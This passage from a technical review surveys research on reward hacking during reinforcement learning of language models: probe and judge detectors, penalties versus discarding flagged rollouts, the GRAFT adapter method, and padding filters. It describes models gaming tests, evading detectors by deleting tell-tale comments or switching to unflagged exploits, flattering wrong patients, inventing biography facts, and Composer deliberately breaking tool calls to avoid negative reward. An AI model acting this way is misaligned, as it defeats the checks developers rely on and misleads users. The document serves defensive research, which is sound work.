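In the medical environment, the model answers patients' questions that each end with a leading question. Half of the leading questions suggest a wrong answer, such as "Doesn't smoking actually help strengthen my gums and protect against cavities?" The model earns 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. The exploit is sycophancy, which the original model already showed sometimes.

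In the biography environment, the model writes a paragraph about a well-known person and earns reward for correct facts, the number of facts and the quality of the writing. The number of facts counts double, and models learned to exploit this loophole by filling their biographies with invented dates, names and awards.

The table gives the change in hacking, in percentage points, compared with training without a detector.

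| Environment and detector | Basic penalty | With the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In medical chat, both improved detectors reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe caught 75% of sycophantic answers but also discarded 48% of innocent ones. Even so, the model gave correct advice only 1.2 percentage points less often than without a detector.

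The biography probe failed mainly because the exploits that developed during reinforcement learning did not resemble the examples the probe was trained on. It caught 68% of prepared examples but only about 30% of these exploits. In this environment, there was slightly more hacking with easier problems and discarding than in the same setup without them.

The improved judge eliminated hacking in the biographies, but the model still learned less than it could have. The share of correct facts was 23% before training and 11% after training without a detector. It was 32% with the improved judge, and 49% when the number of facts did not count double.

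Some of this success depended on knowing the exploit. Wong and colleagues chose the probes' thresholds using labelled examples from the same environments, which a developer facing an unknown loophole would not have. They suggest setting the thresholds from the false-positive rate in the first 15 to 20 updates instead. They have also made their claims more modest. In the abstract of an earlier version, they reported that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%, while in the November 2026 version they say that some of the interventions returned hacking to its level before training.

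### Probes trained on the exploit itself

*Steering RL Training*, the first coding study, seems to contradict these results, because its probe penalty left no hacking in any run. The main difference is that its probe was trained on examples of the same loophole, while the basic probe in the later study was trained only on general examples of deception. The first study also had fewer and shorter runs.

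The later study supports this explanation. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on exploits from three coding runs that had no detector, and a penalty based on this probe suppressed hacking. Repeating those three runs with the same seeds produced no representation drift either. With seven new seeds, which changed the order of the training problems, the drift averaged −0.32, at least as large as with the basic probe.

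So the better probe prevented hacking even though it deteriorated in most runs. The first study could hardly have detected such a decline, because each of its probe-penalty runs contained at most three exploits, too few to measure recall during training.

Jiang and colleagues also trained their detectors on exploits by the same model, Qwen3-8B, in similar tasks. They compared penalties based on five kinds of evidence, all with a weight of 10. The table covers updates 140 to 240. Its last column gives the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen exploit above a randomly chosen honest solution. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

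| Evidence the detector uses | Cheating among passing answers | AUC on the model's own passing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Activations while writing the code | 0.5% | 0.89 |
| Activations after a question about truthfulness | 1.1% | 0.91 |
| 22 features of the code and tests | 1.2% | 0.98 |
| 7 features, mainly expected outputs copied into the code | 4.7% | 0.99 |
| Word frequencies | 19.8% | 0.14 |

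Only the word-frequency detector clearly failed because the model learned to evade it. Before training, most hardcoded solutions named the shortcut in a comment, which made them easy to recognize. Under the penalty, the model largely stopped writing such comments but kept hardcoding the outputs. The detector ended up rating exploits as less likely to be hacks than honest solutions, and it gave 339 of 344 exploits a score below 0.5. The activation detector, which was not used in this training, flagged 96% of them.

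The code features were harder to evade, because a program that prints a memorized answer usually has to contain that answer, even if a comment is deleted. Using only the seven features let more cheating through, but their AUC stayed high, so evasion was probably not the reason.

Results varied widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. For the word-frequency penalty, the 95% interval for the cheating rate is 0.5% to 48%, because the remaining exploits were concentrated in a few runs. The AUCs for the two activation-based detectors are also imprecise, because so few exploits were left to test the detectors on.

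Jiang and colleagues also found signs of a shift in the model's activations. They measured the direction in which activations differed between cheating and honest solutions, then compared this direction before and after training using a similarity score that equals 1 if it is unchanged. The similarity was 0.95 while the model was writing code and 0.61 at the question about truthfulness. This could mean that the signal during code writing is more stable, but the first figure averages over hundreds of tokens and the second comes from a single position, so they are not fully comparable.

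These results are encouraging for detectors trained on relevant exploits, but the pressure to evade was much weaker than in the run_tests() experiments. Jiang and colleagues used 8 rollouts per update, so their longest runs, of 360 updates, contained only 2,880 rollouts. A 400-update run by Wong and colleagues contained 102,400. A stronger KL term, which keeps the model close to its original version, is less likely to explain the difference in results. When Jiang and colleagues weakened this term a thousandfold, the cheating rate under the activation penalty was still only 0.3%.

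### Why outcome checks are harder to evade

Hidden tests run the submitted code, so explanations, missing comments and changes in the model's activations do not affect the result. The code passes only if it returns the right outputs for inputs the model has not been given. Likewise, a file comparison detects a changed test file however the model describes the change. Most ways to avoid being flagged by such checks involve doing the task or leaving the tests alone.

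Outcome checks can still have gaps, and training can teach a model to exploit them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment that used GRPO to train a model with rewards for passing a set of imperfect tests. The share of answers the tests accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five seeds.

Each of these runs used only 320 rollouts, but more than half of the model's accepted answers were already wrong after an earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning, so it did not have to discover the weakness by itself. The experiment therefore shows how quickly training can amplify a known weakness, but gives little evidence of how long a model would take to find a new one.

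The tests in that experiment supplied the reward, but a hidden test used as a detector can have the same problem if its result changes the reward. Gaps in tests are easier to repair than a probe that has drifted. When a developer finds a wrong program that the tests accept, they can add a test that it fails and run it on every stored rollout to see how long the model has been using the gap. Later changes in the model's activations won't affect how the new test works.

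## What happens when the check misses a whole kind of exploit?

A detector can also fail without the model learning to evade it. If the detector never flags one kind of exploit, training only has to shift the model from exploits that lose reward to exploits that keep it. The semantic evasion that Wong and colleagues observed is a milder version of this, because their probe missed about half of all exploits from the start.

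Increasing the penalty doesn't help when the detector misses a whole kind of exploit. The break-even penalty is the gain from an exploit divided by the detector's recall, and the recall for that kind is zero, so no penalty is large enough.

### The word missing from the detector's list

In a toy experiment by Ward and colleagues, the small model SmolLM2-135M answers questions such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns 1.0. On questions about colour, the scoring program also adds 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", up to a total of 0.3. The detector flags all of these words except "indeed". "A banana is actually yellow" and "A banana is indeed yellow" therefore both earn 1.1, but the detector flags only the first.

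Without any intervention, the trained model often used both "indeed" and "actually". With a penalty for flagged answers, it consistently used "indeed".

Suppose, for example, that in a group of eight correct answers, one contains "actually", one contains "indeed" and six contain neither. The table gives their advantages with the penalty of 10 that the researchers chose for this environment.

| Response | "actually" | "indeed" | Neither word |
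|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Zero | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Penalize by 10 | −2.65 | +0.40 | +0.37 |
| Discard | none | +2.45 | −0.41 |

Under the heavy penalty, "indeed" at first scores barely higher than a plain answer, because the single very low reward accounts for most of the standard deviation. But once the model stops writing "actually", the bonus of 0.1 is the only difference in reward within the group, and "indeed" gets the same +2.65 as under zeroing.

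### Countdown-Code with a detector for one exploit

Ward and colleagues found the same shift in Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, the number puzzle in which the model hands in both a solution and the test that checks it. As in the original study, the model first learned to imitate a set of solutions that included some cheats. Before reinforcement learning, it hacked in 4.7% of rollouts, mainly in three ways:

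- It replaced the test with one that always passes (2.0%).
- It deleted the part of the test that checks whether the solution uses each number exactly once (1.6%).
- It changed the numbers or the target to get an easier puzzle (0.8%).

One puzzle asks for 98 from 44, 19 and 35. With the number check deleted, even the bare expression "98" would pass.

The researchers used a detector that flags every always-passing test and nothing else, to imitate a developer who knows about only one exploit.

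Without intervention, the model replaced the test with one that always passed in most rollouts. Two of the three training runs collapsed, and the models ended up solving far fewer puzzles than before. With a penalty, the always-passing tests disappeared, but the model deleted the number check in about 26% of rollouts, with similar results for every penalty size. Penalties did reduce hacking in the original study by Khalifa and colleagues, but the check in that study covered every exploit.

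A developer with this detector would think that the penalty had worked. To simulate how a developer would choose a model, Ward and colleagues ranked theirs by training reward minus twice the rate of detected hacks, both of which a developer could measure. Excluding models trained with their own method, the highest-ranked model was a penalized one that actually hacked in 28% of rollouts.

The damage also spread to other tasks. On LeetCode problems where the model could see and edit a test, the penalized models hardcoded the expected outputs in 29% of their answers, compared with 9% for the starting model, although hardcoding was not possible in Countdown-Code. The three penalized runs differed widely, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

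### Which missed exploit takes over

The model's habits before training may help explain why it settled on deleting the number check. In the mathematics experiments of *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the first exploit to take off had the highest product of two rates, how often the model produced that kind of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted it. This held in all 12 main runs with hacking, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first exploit in only six.

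In Countdown-Code, every successful exploit earns the same reward. By the same reasoning, the next most common exploit should take over once a penalty has removed the always-passing tests. That exploit was deleting the number check, and it did take over.

The mathematics study also tested the effect of closing one loophole. In two runs, the researchers used a rule to reject the kind of answer that had taken over in an earlier run with the same seed. Hacking still broke out with a different kind of answer, only 10 updates later in one run and 20 in the other. This was probably faster than in most real training, because the researchers had planted 14 kinds of worthless answers in the model's fine-tuning data, which the model almost never produced otherwise.

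A patch can also be too narrow. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes training environments based on pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, in which many patches targeted the visible wording of an exploit. The model followed the patches literally but kept using the same underlying exploit.

### Discarding leaves the same gap

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, discarding flagged rollouts prevented the drift in activations that made a probe less accurate, but discarding does not offer similar protection against kinds of exploit the check misses. In Ward and colleagues' six toy environments, hacking continued in the missed forms whether training penalized or discarded flagged answers.

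The colour questions are one of the six environments. In another, the model should repeat a phrase once but earns extra reward for repeating it more often, and the detector misses repetitions with other words in between. In a sorting task, the model can earn reward by copying the list unsorted, and the detector misses copies with commas between the numbers. Another environment rewards flattery, and the detector catches only answers that contain "beautiful".

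Discarding the detected exploits leaves the algorithm only honest answers to compare the missed ones with. The models already used the missed kinds of exploit in 0.2% to 6.4% of their answers before training, depending on the environment. On the colour questions, the detector missed four fifths of the exploits from the beginning.

### GRAFT: letting the model learn the exploit, then removing it

Ward and colleagues propose a different use for an incomplete detector. Their method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT), leaves the reward of flagged rollouts alone and controls which part of the network learns from them:

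1. The developer freezes the original model and adds two equally large sets of new neurons to every layer. These are the retain adapter and the forget adapter. For Qwen3-8B, they add about 0.7% to the model's size.
2. The model generates rollouts with both adapters switched on, and every exploit keeps its full reward.
3. Rollouts that the detector does not flag update both adapters. Flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
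4. The model also practises anchor tasks, which ideally offer no way to hack, with the forget adapter switched off. These update only the retain adapter. The Countdown-Code experiment used ordinary LeetCode problems, with 64 anchor rollouts for every 1,024 puzzle rollouts.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The doubling in step 3 makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged exploits more slowly than unflagged ones, so the detector would act as a mild penalty.

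GRAFT also leaves flagged rollouts out of the group's average but includes them in the standard deviation. For example, eight attempts at a puzzle might include two correct solutions, four honest failures and two flagged exploits that also pass. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the six unflagged rollouts average 0.33 and the standard deviation of all eight is 0.5. Correct solutions and exploits then get an advantage of +1.33, and failures get −0.67.

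The retain adapter therefore learns from the same six rollouts as it would if the developer had discarded the exploits. But under GRAFT, the model that generates the rollouts is still free to use the exploit that the detector catches, and this makes a large difference.

### Results with Qwen3-8B and larger models

The table compares hacking rates in Countdown-Code.

| Model | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
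| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged rollouts | About 26% |
| Two adapters, every rollout updates both, one deleted afterwards | About 22% |
| GRAFT, both adapters switched on | Up to 38%, counting only always-passing tests |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.6% |

The third row shows that deleting an arbitrary set of recently trained neurons doesn't remove the hacking. For deletion to work, the detector has to select which rollouts train which adapter.

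On puzzles without an editable test, the GRAFT models solved about 16 percentage points more than the starting model, on a par with the best alternatives. Training on the LeetCode anchor tasks alone also taught no hacking, but it improved puzzle solving only slightly. So most of the gain came from training on the puzzles, even though the model often cheated on them.

In the six toy environments, GRAFT left less hacking than any other method and still improved on the starting model. In this setup, however, the finished model had some training against the detector, because a fifth of all rollouts came from anchor tasks in the same hackable environment, where flagged answers received a penalty of 2.

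In a separate test, the anchors were questions on which hacking earned nothing. With one anchor rollout for every 16 others, GRAFT still ended with no hacking. With ordinary penalties, hacking remained in five of the six environments even when half of all rollouts came from these questions.

The researchers also adapted GRAFT to the supervised fine-tuning experiment with Qwen3-32B described earlier. When explicitly instructed to look for shortcuts, the GRAFT model never hacked, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked in about 30% of tasks. Both solved a similar share of tasks correctly. Ward and colleagues point out that developers may not want a model to refuse to hack on request, but the result suggests that GRAFT weakened the underlying tendency to hack. Without the instruction, models trained with most methods hacked in fewer than 5% of tasks, and GRAFT was not clearly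 better than the others.

### Where GRAFT fails

Models trained with GRAFT often perform somewhat worse on the intended task than models trained with a penalty. One possible reason is that honest rollouts update both adapters, so deleting the forget adapter can remove useful skills along with the hacking.

The problem is worse if the model hacks in every rollout, because it then has no honest solutions to learn from. This happened in a version of the sorting task where the model could not easily tell which lists it would be rewarded for copying. It copied all of them and never learned to sort. Penalties did slightly better here, because they made sorting worthwhile in more cases.

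Anchor tasks can be essential. Without them, performance fell to near zero in two of the toy environments and below the starting model's in another, although it hardly changed in Countdown-Code (77.8% without anchors, 79.2% with them). A developer who needs GRAFT because the training environments may contain unknown exploits will also find it hard to be sure that the anchor tasks are free of exploits.

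For GRAFT to work, what the forget adapter learns must also carry over to exploits that the detector misses. In a toy environment about adding numbers, the researchers swapped the words that the detector caught with those it missed, and the GRAFT model then hacked about 60% of the time. The same swap did little harm in two other environments, which the researchers attribute to the detector still catching a substantial share of the exploits. But GRAFT worked on the colour questions even though the detector initially missed four fifths of the exploits there, so a developer can't easily predict from the share caught whether the method will work.

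Missing some exploits of the kinds the detector recognized was less of a problem. The researchers lowered recall on these kinds in steps from 100% to 10%. At every step, GRAFT left less hacking than a penalty did, though often with worse task performance.

Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties fail, so the results cannot show how often penalties fail in practice because the check misses a kind of exploit. But they did not tune the split between caught and missed exploits to favor GRAFT. When only half of the Countdown-Code prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT. This simpler method adds an instruction permitting hacking during training and removes it afterwards.

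### Why confining the exploit might work

In GRAFT, exploits that the detector misses update the retain adapter with full reward, yet the adapter doesn't learn them. Ward and colleagues offer three possible explanations.

One possible explanation, called inoculation, is that the forget adapter has already made every kind of hacking likely. When the model then produces an exploit that the detector misses, the update has little left to change, so the retain adapter learns little from it. Another is absorption, in which the update strengthens hacking features that already exist in the forget adapter instead of building new ones in the retain adapter.

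Both require the forget adapter to learn something broader than the flagged exploit, and there is some evidence that it does. With both adapters switched on, the Countdown-Code model hardcoded outputs in 31% of its answers to the LeetCode problems with an editable test, although it had never been able to do so in training. Deleting the forget adapter reduced this to 8%, about the level of the starting model. But extra hacking appeared in only one of five variants of the coding prompts that differed more from the training format.

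The direct evidence for absorption is weak. If absorption were strong, updates from missed exploits should be noticeably larger in the forget adapter than in the other adapter, but the two did not differ clearly in exploratory toy experiments. The best evidence on inoculation is indirect. In the Qwen3-32B experiment, GRAFT did better than a method that first trained a forget adapter on the labelled hacks and then froze it, so a fixed inoculation is probably not the whole explanation.

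The remaining explanation is that a model that already earns full reward from a visible exploit has little reason to search for a hidden one. Ward and colleagues call this preempting exploration. This explanation fits Countdown-Code, where the missed exploits never became common even with both adapters switched on. It can't explain the supervised experiment, where the model did no exploring, or the toy environments in which the model produced missed exploits throughout training.

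### Can a visible exploit keep the model away from hidden ones?

If a working exploit keeps a model from exploring others, penalizing that exploit could be counterproductive, because the model would then start exploring and could find exploits that the developer cannot detect.

The arithmetic of GRPO partly supports the idea. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts at a hard puzzle, 12 use the visible exploit, one uses a hidden exploit and three fail without using an exploit. Under ordinary GRPO without a penalty, the hidden exploit gets an advantage of +0.48. If a penalty has already eliminated the visible exploit and the other 15 attempts all fail, the hidden exploit gets +3.87, about eight times as much.

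An honest solution in place of the hidden exploit would get the same advantages, so the visible exploit also weakens the incentive to solve the puzzle. GRAFT counteracts this by leaving flagged rollouts out of the average, which raises the advantage of an honest solution in the first group to +1.92, but the hidden exploit would get the same increase. Preemption can therefore protect the retain adapter only if hidden exploits rarely occur.

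A model can also abandon a visible exploit for a hidden one that earns more reward. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, one judge accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. In both runs with this judge, "{" took off first, after 40 updates, because the starting model produced it about four times as often. "Thought process:" took off 10 updates later in one run and 130 later in the other, and by the end it had replaced "{". In a run with a different judge, the answer that earned more reward disappeared from the model's output before it could take over, and the original exploit remained dominant.

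This may explain why Countdown-Code and the toy environments gave different results. No exploit in Countdown-Code can earn more than simply replacing the test. On the colour questions, a model that already writes "actually" can earn another 0.1 by adding "indeed", so using the visible exploit does not remove the incentive to use the hidden one.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) supports preemption less directly. It reports that language-model agents in small gridworlds pursued the nearest reward without exploring alternatives. Models with 14 billion parameters explored no more broadly than those with 1.5 billion. But the agents also failed to discover the safe behavior, so a lack of exploration is not always an advantage.

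The GRAFT experiments cannot settle the question, because they combine a visible exploit with separate adapters. A better test would train the same model in an environment with several known exploits and vary only the treatment of the visible one, leaving its reward alone in some runs and removing it in others. A complete outcome check, not used for training, would count the hidden exploits at every update. Some hidden exploits should earn more reward than the visible one, since equal rewards make it easier for the visible exploit to preempt the others. Researchers should also close the visible loophole partway through and continue training, to find out whether the visible exploit had prevented the hidden ones or only delayed them.

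Even a positive result would leave the developer with a model that hacks, so the approach needs a way to remove the visible exploit afterwards. GRAFT does this by deleting an adapter. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests working on the model's motives instead. Before reinforcement learning, developers would give the model a relatively harmless desire to score well on its current task. When an exploit earns reward, training should strengthen that desire rather than a more dangerous one. After training, the developers would tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does, which should remove its reason to cheat.

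Redwood Research acknowledges that this could make hacking start earlier and happen more often during training. The promise of a maximum score also would not stop a model that exploits tests out of habit. The experiments are still under way.

### Training a correction after the flag

A proposal called "add, don't replace" also leaves the detectable misbehaviour in place, but mainly to keep the detector useful. Suppose a detector flags 5% of a model's rollouts. After each flag, a program prompts the model to try again without misbehaving. The developer trains against the detector using only this second attempt, and the flagged first attempt produces no update.

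The model may still apply what it learns to its first attempts, but the developer would notice because the detector would flag fewer than 5% of them. To prevent this, the developer can store the correction in a separate adapter and switch that adapter on only after a flag. Once the model is in use, the detector should keep flagging about 5% of first attempts, so the developer knows which rollouts need extra attention.

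This does not help with exploits that the detector misses, because they never trigger a second attempt. But the model also gains nothing by shifting its first attempts toward such exploits, because the detector's verdict does not affect how it learns to make first attempts. Only second attempts are under pressure to evade the detector. If the model deleted the number check in 26% of its second attempts, the rate that Ward and colleagues found under a penalty, this would add hidden exploits in only 5% × 26% = 1.3% of all tasks. That estimate assumes that the correction affects only second attempts, which an experiment would have to confirm.

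## What goes wrong when flagged rollouts are thrown away?

If discarding a failed rollout removes its negative reward, a model can learn to get its failures discarded. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran into this problem with its coding model Composer.

### Broken tool calls in Composer

Cursor trains Composer partly on interactions with real users, turning their reactions into rewards. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which must be in the right format. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

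Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1 and Composer has a 10% chance of success. Trying then earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8 on average, while breaking the call gets the rollout discarded, which is worth 0. Breaking the call is better than trying whenever the chance of success is below 50%. If a broken call also earns −1, trying is better even with a 10% chance of success.

Shifting the rewards to +2 and 0 doesn't help under GRPO. Trying would then be worth 0.2, but failures would still have a negative advantage whenever the model sometimes succeeds. The three-option model described earlier has the same 50% threshold, because a discarded behaviour becomes more likely as long as failures outnumber successes.

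Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. Cursor discarded nothing here, but the model had again found a way to avoid a bad score.

### Reward on condition of not being flagged

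Discarding flagged rollouts trains the model to earn a high average reward on the rollouts that remain. The model is deployed without this filtering, so users also get the kinds of rollout that the developer discarded.

Under GRPO, this description can be exact. If flagged rollouts don't count towards the group's average and the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the expected update on each problem follows the gradient of

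average reward given that the rollout is not flagged

The success rate among the rollouts that are kept does not take into account the share that were flagged. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, of which 4 succeed and 12 fail. If 8 of the failed attempts end in a broken tool call and the developer discards them, the success rate among the rest rises from 25% to 50%, even though the model has not solved the problem any more often.

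The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports a direct measurement of this bias in training on mathematics problems. The developers tried several ways of giving zero advantage to truncated answers, which hit the length limit before they were finished. One variant, Adv-Mask-Before, removes truncated answers before computing advantages, as its name suggests. Wong and colleagues do the same with flagged rollouts. Under Adv-Mask-Before, accuracy on complete answers kept rising, but overall training accuracy fell and the share of truncated answers grew.

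A developer who tracked only the rollouts that were kept would have seen steady progress. Logging the share of rollouts discarded, and the success rate when those rollouts are counted as failures, would reveal the problem.

### Masking answers that run too long

Truncated answers are the best-studied case of discarding, largely because of *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. By default, the developers gave truncated answers a negative reward. They worried that this punished sound reasoning for being long, so they masked, or discarded, these answers instead. The model they trained, Qwen2.5-32B, then improved from 30 to 36 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

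A length penalty added later raised the score from 38 to 41. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to 1.0 at the 20,480-token limit, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1.

The blogger kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, argues that masking is a mistake. Nobody removes the model's overlong answers after training, and masking them during training does nothing to discourage them. Kalomaze calls masking "the absence of pressure." Harder problems also tend to need longer reasoning, so a length filter removes more of the training data on those problems.

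The length penalty, by contrast, favours short correct answers over long ones. The documentation for the training library verl says that most of DAPO's experiments, including the best one, left out the filter because it overlapped with the penalty. In kalomaze's view, the two don't overlap, because only the penalty discourages length.

The essay's cautionary example is Open-R1, a Hugging Face project. The Open-R1 team called the filter essential for stability, but later found that rewards rose while test results got worse. The team blamed small batches. kalomaze suspects the filter, but concedes that too many other things differed to prove it was the cause.

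kalomaze also criticizes DAPO for computing the group's average before masking, so that truncated answers still influence it. This may actually be an advantage. Suppose a group has two correct answers, two wrong ones and four truncated ones, with rewards of +1 for correct answers and −1 for all others:

| Order | Correct | Wrong | Truncated | Sum over complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average first, then mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | none | +2.31 |
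| Mask first, then average | +1 | −1 | none | 0 |

In the first row, the update makes complete answers more likely overall and truncated ones therefore less likely, so training still discourages length somewhat despite the mask. This is consistent with the Skywork result, where the share of truncated answers grew when the mask came first. Exploits, as shown earlier, have the opposite effect unless the developer first sets their reward to zero.

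Evidence from other experiments is mixed. In *VL Norm* (2025), a model trained on number puzzles wrote the longest answers when overlong ones were masked, probably because they received no penalty, and the shortest with DAPO's length penalty. Neither method improved results. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that masking lengthened answers when the limit was 20,000 tokens but shortened them when it was 8,000. Discarding a behaviour can therefore make it more or less common, and the developer has little control over which.

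### Are exploits different from overlong answers?

A developer could reply to kalomaze that discarding an exploit removes a wrong reward, whereas discarding an overlong answer removes an honest attempt whose reward is only missing. The answer was cut off, so nobody knows whether it would have been correct.

This is a good argument against leaving the reward unchanged, but a weak one for discarding the rollout instead of zeroing its reward. A developer who has run the real tests knows what reward the exploit should have earned and can record it. The *MiMo-V2.6* team, which zeroes confirmed hacks and keeps them in the group, reports that these hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training. The team had also repaired many environments beforehand and kept auditing rollouts during training, so zeroing may not be the main reason. kalomaze's main objection still applies, since a model can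 exploit a user's tests after training, when no filter removes the result.

The case for discarding is stronger when the correct reward is uncertain, because discarding a wrongly flagged solution does less harm than giving it zero reward. The correct reward for an exploit can also be unknown. When a model copies a bug fix from a newer release, as in the pytest example, nobody learns whether it could have found the fix itself. When a probe flagged the rollouts, discarding them also prevented the drift in activations that penalties caused.

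### Counting flagged rollouts in the average

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, tested a method halfway between zeroing and discarding. Jiang and colleagues cite it as a way to filter how flagged rollouts enter the update, but its target is padding, not exploits. Reasoning models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer. The method, called ProFIL, removes this padding as follows:

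1. The researchers interrupt the original model's reasoning after each step and ask for an answer. Every step after the first correct answer counts as padding.
2. They train a probe to recognize padding from the original model's activations.
3. During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the original model reads each new rollout, and the probe scores the copy's activations.
4. If the average score reaches a threshold, the rollout counts as a reward of zero in the group's average and standard deviation, but gets an advantage of zero.

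The remaining rollouts get the same advantages as under zeroing, while the flagged ones have no direct effect. In the three-option model, this roughly halved the growth of a discarded exploit. The policy also can't evade the probe by changing its own representations, because the probe only reads the activations of a frozen copy.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the probe classified 26.7% of answers as padded after ordinary training and 7.6% after ProFIL. A separate judge without access to the probe's scores rated 49% of answers as free of padding after ordinary training and 73% after ProFIL. Penalizing length shortened the answers but raised the padded share to 37.4%.

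The effect on accuracy is less clear. The ProFIL model reached a higher peak during training, 37% compared with 30% for the ordinary model, but at the end it solved 18.3% of the 131 test problems and the ordinary model solved 21.4%. That is a difference of four problems, and the researchers trained each model only once.

The filter may also have removed many good solutions. Among the ordinary model's answers, the most padded third were correct about 33% of the time and the least padded third about 9%. An exploit detector could cause the same harm if its false positives were mostly correct solutions.

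Parekh and Goyal calculated that a threshold of 0.5 would have removed 59% of rollouts at one checkpoint where the model solved 11% of problems. The stricter threshold of 0.2 that they used on these problems must have removed at least as many. They also propose a threshold that becomes stricter as the success rate falls, which would discard the most data when correct solutions are rarest, but they have only simulated it on saved checkpoints.

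### How much data is lost

Wong and colleagues generate a group of 16 rollouts for each of 16 prompts. If the detector flags half of the rollouts, 128 of the 256 remain, an average of eight per prompt. The table shows how often a group would still contain both successes and failures if rollouts were flagged at random and every group kept the same number.

| Chance of solving the problem | 16 rollouts left | 8 left | 4 left |
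|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 34% | 19% |
| 20% | 97% | 83% | 59% |
| 56% | Almost 100% | 99% | 86% |

The hardest problems lose the most, and hacking also tends to start on them. Wong and colleagues used easier questions in medical chat (the last row shows their average solve rate), which may explain why their probe could discard 48% of innocent answers there with so little harm. They combined discarding with a sensitive detector so that it would also remove many failed or unnecessary attempts to cheat.

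When flagged rollouts are discarded, exploits that the detector misses make up a larger share of the batch. Suppose a batch of 256 rollouts contains 50 correct solutions and 10 missed exploits. If the detector wrongly discards half of the correct solutions, the ratio of correct solutions to missed exploits falls from 5:1 to 2.5:1. This ratio matters more than the absolute size of the update, because AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, largely compensates for overall changes in signal strength.

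One run in the first coding study, from December 2025, failed in this way. The researchers used a probe to flag rollouts and discarded the flagged ones. The probe became less accurate early in training and flagged more and more rollouts, until the researchers were discarding over half of each batch. The few exploits the probe missed then had much more influence on training, and the run ended in hacking. The researchers found no consistent feature in the answers that explained the increase in flags.

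In another run, which used a judge, the average answer grew to over 1,000 tokens just as the judge began to flag nearly everything. The judge was wrong about most of the longest answers, and a few missed exploits were again enough to start an outbreak. The model may have learned to write long answers because the judge often misclassified them. But each pattern appeared in only one or two runs, so neither is firm evidence of a general tendency.

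Discarding too many rollouts can also stop learning even when there is no hacking. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which many good answers reached the length limit. A setting that masked truncated answers removed most of the batch, and the remaining groups rarely contained both successes and failures. The reward stopped rising, and the training loss didn't show why. The developers solved the problem by raising the length limit.

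### Replacing, capping or penalizing

Sampling replacements restores the size of the batch but takes more compute. If the detector flags a share q of rollouts, the developer has to generate 1 / (1 − q) times as many, which is twice as many at q = 50% and ten times as many at q = 90%.

The closest measurement comes from DAPO, which replaces groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. This raised the AIME score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single step in the recipe, and training reached the same performance faster. The result shows that filling the batch with useful groups helps, but not what happens when the gaps in the batch come from discarding rollouts that a detector flagged.

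Replacement rollouts also don't remove the selection bias, because they have to pass the same filter. If they come from new prompts, the batch shifts towards problems where the detector flags fewer rollouts, which are probably the easier ones. Generating more rollouts for the original prompt avoids this shift, but can take a long time if the model exploits that problem in almost every attempt.

A cap on the share of discarded rollouts has better experimental support, though again only for truncated answers. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared masking all truncated answers, none, and a random fraction. With full masking, coding performance rose quickly and then fell. Partial masking improved performance more slowly, but training was more stable and final performance was better than with full masking or none. Masking only 30% was enough to make answers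 lengthen about as fast as they did with full masking.

Li and colleagues also never masked answers that ended in repetition, so the model could not use the mask to avoid being penalized for them.

A cap on discarded rollouts can work for exploits only if the developer zeroes the reward of any exploit that the cap keeps in training. In these experiments, the truncated answers that weren't masked generally counted as failures, but an exploit that wasn't discarded would keep its full reward. One sensible approach would be to zero the reward for exploits that an outcome check confirms and discard only the doubtful cases, up to the cap.

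The remaining option is to discard flagged rollouts at first and switch to a penalty once the flag rate passes some limit. None of these studies tested such a switch. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) comes closest, because it compared masking overlong answers with penalizing them, at several length limits. Masking was clearly better at 8,000 tokens and slightly better at 16,000, and made almost no difference at 24,000. A higher limit cuts off fewer sound answers, so the negative reward penalizes fewer of them by mistake.

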